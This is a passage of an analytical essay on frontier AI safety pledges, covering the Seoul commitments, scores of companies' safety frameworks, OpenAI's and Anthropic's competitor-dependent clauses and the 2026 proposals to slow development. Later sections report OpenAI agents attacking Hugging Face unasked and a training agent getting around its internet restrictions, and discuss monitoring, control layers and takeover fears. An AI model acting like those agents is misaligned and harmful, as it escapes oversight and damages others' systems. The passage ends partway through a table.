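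The findings on information sharing come closest to measuring a shared result. All 16 companies belonged to a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only nine shared non-public information with other companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic shared it with the government. Joining was easy and didn't ensure that members shared anything useful with each other.

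None of these figures measures how much the pledge changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Estimating the pledge's effect would require knowing what each company did before it signed.

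### The frameworks that followed Seoul

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found frameworks from twelve companies, ten of them among the original 16 signatories. Four other original signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, had published none, nor had 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined later. The evaluation does not mention the remaining two original signatories, IBM and Samsung. The six companies without frameworks missed a clear deadline for something entirely within their control, whatever their rivals did.

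Stelling and her co-authors, who worked at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gave vague wording such as "we may consider" a lower score than a firm promise. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked the results for consistency.

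| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. Many of the 65 criteria were not in the Seoul text, so the scores do not show what share of their Seoul promises companies kept. The scores do not measure conduct either. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on it. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

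The ranking depends on the evidence used. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework contains more explicit commitments.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of the weakness therefore comes from companies choosing not to adopt better practices that their competitors have already published. This supports the case for letting companies experiment, but so far few have copied one another's best ideas.

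Anthropic's leading score is for a policy it has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2, from May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3, which dropped its earlier promise to pause unilaterally.

### Promises to halt

The strongest sentence in the Seoul text commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework on whether it contained a clear policy of halting development when safeguards proved insufficient. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, and most of the other eight companies scored 25% or less.

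Even the four best policies left large gaps. OpenAI promised to halt development at its most serious level of capability but did not say whether it would withdraw models already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training but used looser language about models it had released. Meta would stop only if its model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". All four companies had signed a firm promise at Seoul, but the policies meant to carry it out gave them more leeway.

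Several frameworks also took rivals' models into account, although the Seoul text had not. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Meta's condition works similarly, because a model cannot uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model already does. Anthropic and OpenAI had comparable clauses. The argument for these clauses is that if an equally dangerous model is already on sale, a company that holds back its own loses business without making anyone much safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

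Small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰), yet neither company has broken its own rule. A fixed threshold would have stopped each of them eventually, and a common one would have stopped both at the same level of risk.

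Companies also weakened their safety frameworks. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. Google DeepMind originally set one threshold at roughly double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, but later referred only to "historical rates". The Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes publicly, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these. A company may have good reasons for such changes, and the timing at xAI does not prove a motive.

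### From pledge to law

Defenders of the joint pledges can answer that the pledges were never meant to work alone. The White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In August 2024, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described three frameworks that contained the main elements of the Seoul pledge. Stelling and colleagues later assessed twelve frameworks. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. Legislators could build on a document that many companies had already learned to write.

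This is the best argument for the pledges, and it holds up for publishing frameworks, but it is less certain how much of the credit belongs to Seoul. Anthropic had published its policy in 2023, and the three frameworks that METR described came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had strong reasons of their own to show that they took safety seriously. Seoul probably contributed most clearly by spreading the practice to companies that might not otherwise have adopted it. The six signatories without a framework show why a law was still useful. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including the EU AI Act and US rules for medical devices, and rated voluntary commitments by leading developers the weakest in design, though this was one analyst's judgement.

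The law has done less to support the promise to halt. Under SB 53, a company can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, which is little compared with the €70 million that the imaginary heavy-car maker would have owed for exceeding its EU limit. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also encourages them to write rules that are hard to break. A developer that keeps training past a certain test score can violate its framework if it said it "will" stop there, but probably not if it said it "may" stop.

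The EU code offers a partial remedy. It commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as meeting and exceeding best practice. A company can therefore fall short even if it fully follows its own framework, and the standard rises when a competitor finds a better method. The AI Office, which receives the frameworks, could also become the outside judge that the Seoul pledge lacked. To hold companies to the same threshold, it would still have to give them the same test and decide how much risk is too much.

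## How OpenAI and Anthropic wrote rivals into their policies

OpenAI promised in 2018 to help any careful competitor that was about to overtake it. In 2025 it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a careless competitor released a dangerous system. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, alone if necessary, if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with commitments that depend on its competitors.

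### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit research laboratory. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

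The clause is a conditional pledge, but the firm that makes it requires nothing in return. A firm that has fallen behind has a strong reason to skip safety tests, and under this clause it would stop competing instead. Two firms could both adopt the clause without contradiction, because only the one that is behind would have to stop.

The condition in OpenAI's Charter for helping a rival is hard to apply. The rival must have the right values, take safety seriously, be close to AGI and be ahead of OpenAI. The Charter gives a measure only for closeness, where a typical condition might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A project with a 3% chance of success each month has about a 52% chance over 24 months, so OpenAI should start helping it. At 2.5% a month, the chance is about 46%, and OpenAI may keep competing. No one can forecast AGI precisely enough to tell these two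 cases apart.

OpenAI would also have to admit that it was behind. If it gave itself and its rival the same 60% chance of building AGI, it could argue that the rival was not going to build it first. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether it was behind and whether the rival's values were good enough. Companies that regularly accuse each other of recklessness are unlikely to approve of each other's values.

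OpenAI could not carry out the pledge alone even if it wanted to, because the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The rival might not want a competitor's staff near its models, and competition authorities might object to a promise to stop competing. Keeping the promise has also become much harder since 2018, because OpenAI now has investors who expect a return. Its board would have to tell them that the company had lost and would be helping the winner. The clause sets no penalty for failing to invoke it.

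### OpenAI's permission to relax its safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that could cause severe harm, and requires stronger safeguards at two levels of capability, High and Critical. The version of April 2025 considered what should happen if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements for that type of risk, on these conditions:

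- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI would take on a duty under the Charter if a rival behaved well, and the framework would release it from a duty if a rival behaved badly.

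The condition about overall risk is stricter than the condition about staying more protective than the rival. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 40% of the people who try to misuse its model, and OpenAI's stop 99%. If the safeguards fail independently, someone who tries both models succeeds about 60% of the time. If OpenAI lowered its figure to 50%, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the attacker's chance would rise to 80%. Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would be harmless only if everyone who could beat the weaker version could already beat the rival's. OpenAI would judge for itself whether that was the case, but it would have to announce the change, so outsiders could challenge its judgment.

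Google DeepMind also tied some safeguards to its rivals' actions, but more loosely. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not commit to checking what rivals were doing or to staying ahead of them, and it did not specify how many would have to hold out before it could do the same.

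### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was stricter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to protect them.

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If one of its models reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place. This was a pledge about Anthropic's own conduct, since the trigger was a finding about its own models.

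Anthropic's policy mentioned rivals only in its exceptions. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

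The promise had some effect. Anthropic began using its third level of safeguards in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous content. It also found these safeguards affordable. The promise had not yet required anything that would have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers.

### Why Anthropic replaced it

Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, partly because its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not prove that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could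 not make a convincing public case with this evidence.

Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to comply with them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

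The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others train and deploy models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research at the frontier. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

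This argument depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which gives its competitors a reason to race too. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei accepts. If so, a pause that set Anthropic back a few months would not end its influence, although one that left it years behind might.

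Version 3.0 split the old promise into two columns of a table, one for what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, for example, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work, search them for signs of trouble and run ambitious security projects. Its recommendations for the industry go much further. A developer should make a strong argument that neither the best-resourced states nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one.

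Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry unilaterally. It could therefore complete its own list and still fall far short of the standard it recommends. But the policy requires it to publish regular Risk Reports, which must discuss whether it meets the recommendations.

### The three commitments about competitors

Appendix A of the policy connects the two columns. It lists three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the February wording of all three.

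| Situation | Trigger | Evidence needed | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has built, or will imminently build, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon do so | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has built, or will soon build, a highly capable model can make such an argument | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
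| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic judges whether each of the three situations applies. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and says it will use its best judgement. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development. The officer also interprets the policy.

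The first commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic is 12 months ahead, needs 15 months to make its model safe, and counts any lead above three months as significant. It has to wait nine months, and may then resume with six months of safety work unfinished. The policy gives no figure for a significant lead or for "soon".

Secrecy among rivals makes this duty less likely to arise. Anthropic must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, and that evidence is hard to get when a competitor hides its training plans. The requirement protects Anthropic from pausing by mistake while a rival catches up, but it also lets Anthropic continue when it doesn't know whether a competitor will soon build one.

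The second commitment comes closest to a shared threshold, since Anthropic would have to reach a level of safety that others had already reached. It could also require a long delay, lasting until Anthropic caught up. But it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model is safe. Suppose there are four such competitors, all of them safe. If Anthropic has an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will get evidence about all four only 24% of the time. Competitors can raise that figure by publishing proof of their safeguards, which Anthropic hopes the appendix will encourage.

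If every developer adopted this clause, they could all comply with it whether they all had strong safeguards or all had none. For the same reason, two firms that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep racing. One developer would have to make a strong safety case first. Anthropic could do so under the first commitment, but only while it had a clear lead.

The third commitment is the easiest to trigger, because it depends on one safeguard at one competitor and doesn't require a highly capable model. It also requires the least of Anthropic. If a rival developed a better way to detect attempts to make weapons, Anthropic would have to try to match it but could keep releasing models in the meantime. The cost limit excludes safeguards that are cheap for the rival but expensive for Anthropic, for example because the rival designs its own chips.

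### When a model counts as highly capable

Both commitments that can require a delay depend on the phrase "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automating AI research. Under version 3.4, the company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

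A doubling means making two years' progress in one. If the useful scale of training would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

The second comparison can make a large difference. Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year and would now fall to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold is not met because it requires 20 units. Anthropic clarified this in July, explaining that the threshold should detect progress that is about to speed up even more, while progress in this example might continue at the same pace. The change also affects Anthropic's duties towards competitors, although Appendix A stayed the same.

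METR, an outside reviewer, soon tested the definition. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had crossed it.

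On 9 November 2026, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its share offering, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

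It is unclear whether the commitments in Appendix A apply to Anthropic yet, because they refer to a highly capable *model*. Anthropic might say that it doesn't have one, but the first commitment also applies if it "will imminently develop" one. That may be the case, since Anthropic expects its future models to double the pace of progress. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which models it meant or when it expected them.

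Judging by expectation avoids waiting for proof that could come too late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check forecasts that are withheld, and METR reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

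### Four scenarios

The following examples show the effect of Appendix A when Anthropic has built a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that it is safe.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that its nearest competitor is two years behind, it must delay until it can make a strong safety argument or the competitor has nearly caught up. A pause would put Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage, because it would have time to complete the work before anyone overtook it.

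If two competitors have built equally capable models, both have published convincing safety arguments that outside experts have checked, and no other developer is close, Anthropic must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It cannot justify continuing by arguing that a pause would let reckless firms take the lead, because the firms ahead of it are careful.

Suppose Anthropic has no clear lead and knows little about its competitors' overall safety, but has strong evidence that one of them has a better method of detecting sabotage by AI models, which Anthropic could copy cheaply. Under its policy, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match the method, but it may continue training meanwhile.

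If three competitors have models as capable as Anthropic's but only two can make strong safety arguments, nothing in the appendix requires Anthropic to delay. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because not *all* its competitors have strong safeguards. The third may require Anthropic to copy a particular safeguard from the two careful firms.

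The last of these scenarios is also the most likely. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei observed that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. The second commitment stops applying if even one firm is careless. If Anthropic alone paused, the third firm's dangerous model would still be in use. Yet the two careful firms show that strong safeguards are achievable, so the argument for proceeding without them is weaker than it would be if every rival were careless. A clause could have required Anthropic to match the careful firms unless it could show that the delay would increase the overall danger.

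Anthropic remains free to pause in this case. In April 2026 it added a statement that the commitments do not prevent it from holding back models in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification in its record of policy updates, since version 3.0 had not taken that freedom away. It later used this kind of discretion when it postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January. But Anthropic could keep a promise to consider pausing without ever pausing.

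The policy does impose procedural requirements. If a major reason for going ahead in the fourth scenario is that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from the careless rival, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of Anthropic's directors, must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also judges that the industry's models pose a high absolute risk, the report must compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Outside experts must review any report on a highly capable model if redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. The board, the Trust and the experts don't have to agree that a delay is unnecessary before a training run starts, but their involvement makes it harder for Anthropic to use a careless rival as a private excuse.

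### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking its word. He argued that people had relied on its earlier commitments, and that withdrawing them made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another, but he credited the company with announcing the change in advance. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, later included the loss of the unilateral commitments in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

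Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, responded to the main criticism in a LessWrong post in February 2026. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause even if its rivals did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work.

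Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or time, including strict filters on biological content and a delay to one of its models. Mowshowitz agrees that these losses were substantial, though he suspects Anthropic had little choice in several cases. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept such losses for safety, but it is less relevant to whether the company kept this particular promise.

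Whether Anthropic breached its promise or revised it depends on what the company did while the promise was in force. A company breaches a pledge if it acts against the version that applies at the time. It revises a pledge if it first changes the text through a procedure it had announced, and then acts under the new version. Anthropic has done both on a small scale. In 2024 it admitted completing a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, a trivial breach. It then revised the pledge by extending the interval to six months.

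By this test, the change of February 2026 was a revision. The policy had allowed changes approved by the board from the start. Two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had also concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old policy's threshold for automated research. If that was right, Anthropic had not crossed the threshold without the required safeguards. However, Anthropic made this judgement itself, and acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the threshold had been crossed.

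The timing also supports the critics. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it could see that keeping it might soon harm the company, and a pledge is credible only if it holds at such times. Anthropic could not rely on its exception for reckless rivals, because it had conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it used its general power to rewrite the policy. The first soy traders to leave the moratorium had the same problem, because they could not yet point to others leaving.

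Karnofsky's reply is a strong answer to anyone who thought the policy could never change, but the 2024 footnote and the new appendix also differ on what Anthropic must do when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Before February 2026, it had to keep its safeguards or pause unless a rival's conduct justified an exception, so it would have had to hold back. Since then, it has had to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are safe, so without that evidence it may continue.

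Anthropic can answer that the old rule would have made it pause because it lacked information, possibly while a careless rival took the lead. That is a reasonable objection to an unconditional pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up the default instead of keeping the promise to pause and widening the exception. The best explanation is the one Anthropic gave about the later safeguards. If no company could meet them alone, the exception would have applied so often that the promise would have meant little.

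Whether anyone was wronged depends partly on who relied on the promise. Amodei has written that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. An employee who turned down another job because Anthropic had promised to pause has a stronger complaint than a member of the public who only approved of the policy. That employee could have read the revision clause, but the company also gained from the impression that it would not use the clause.

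Anthropic was honest in publishing its revision, but it gave very little warning. Version 3.0 took effect on the day the company announced it, which its rules allow because they only require publication on or before the effective date. Anyone who had relied on the old version had no time to object or make other plans. Anthropic could change Appendix A in the same way, so a competitor that invested in strong safeguards because of the commitment there might find it removed before the competitor could trigger it.

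Anthropic handles its less binding goals more carefully in one respect. It has pledged to try not to weaken them simply because it cannot achieve them, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals it has completed or changed. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its reward programme by 1 January 2027. Anthropic has since removed the goal from its current list, but readers can still compare it with the result because the archive gives the original text, the target date and the date Anthropic says it finished, 6 October 2026.

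## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI together

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down together. Each company also held back some of its own work, but neither promised to stop if its rivals did. Their statements combine pledges about their own conduct with requests to governments and proposed limits that nobody has yet accepted.

### "If everyone else stops"

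In September 2025 the campaigner Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did. Hassabis came close in January 2026, when he told an interviewer in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

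His answer showed goodwill but fell well short of a conditional pledge. He spoke of supporting a pause but did not say what DeepMind would do or how it would know that the others had stopped. A condition that covers every company and country is also unlikely to be met.

Anthropic took up the idea in June. Its *When AI builds itself* warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, might make people more likely to lose control of AI. According to Scientific American, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. The conditions are sensible, but Anthropic gave few details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did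 not think the call was genuine.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the June proposal as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The criticism is fair if the pledge depends on every developer in the world. It would be weaker against a pledge that named three or four rivals and specified who would check on them.

The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is more modest. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier", but does not ask any company to slow down. It says that industry, government and society may need the option to buy time, and that the tools for doing so do not exist.

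Several signatories have a say in what their companies train, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

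Common knowledge would be enough for the willing neighbours in Tabarrok's thought experiment. Each developer can see from the petition that senior people at its rivals share its worries. But those people signed as individuals, and a company can keep racing even if its chief scientist signed.

### The September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

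He was careful to say that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. An extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
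2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed only to step 1, whatever its rivals do. The embedded evaluators would report incidents, examine the training process as well as finished models, and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Step 2 needs other companies to take part, and it needs government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

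Embedded evaluators could make a later promise to slow down believable, though they do not slow anything down themselves. Evaluators working inside two competing developers could quickly tell each whether the other had stopped, without sharing either's technical secrets.

Other companies' responses ranged from a matching pledge to doubt. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

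OpenAI's reply is a rare case of one AI developer publicly matching another's pledge within days. Anthropic had not made its pledge conditional on a match, so OpenAI could have benefited from a better-supervised rival without doing anything itself. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and the companies have not delivered everything they promised. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but finds that the labs have stopped short of full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

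### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Most of its wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each company commits to four layers of control:

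- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

All four pledges concern each company's own conduct, and the companies say they will keep them whether or not the law requires it. The only thing they agree to do together is meet and establish standards and best practices. The accord does not commit any company to train more slowly or to stop at any level of capability.

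The accord extended outside assessment to companies that had not offered it in September, and Zuckerberg welcomed it as a significant positive step. But an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the third layer, whereas Anthropic had promised evaluators access like an employee's. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The Seoul commitments of 2024 left the same gap. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

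### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had meanwhile paused training of its top AI models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

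In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. A company in that position cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too or using its pause to get ahead. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it paused anyway, but even an indifferent company would have had reason to stop and look for the fault after an agent escaped.

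### Two statements on one day

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a few hours before Altman and Brockman's post. The essay moved from agreements companies might make to requirements Congress should impose. He wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on advancing the frontier without matching progress in safety.

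The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compared the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The fifth element would legally bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match.

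Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. The company may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic used the time to protect its model weights better and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and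 that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up part of the lost time. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up.

Altman and Brockman proposed principles for standards that developers would share. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

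### Who undertook what

The table sorts the main statements by what they commit anyone to do.

| Statement | Made by | Kind |
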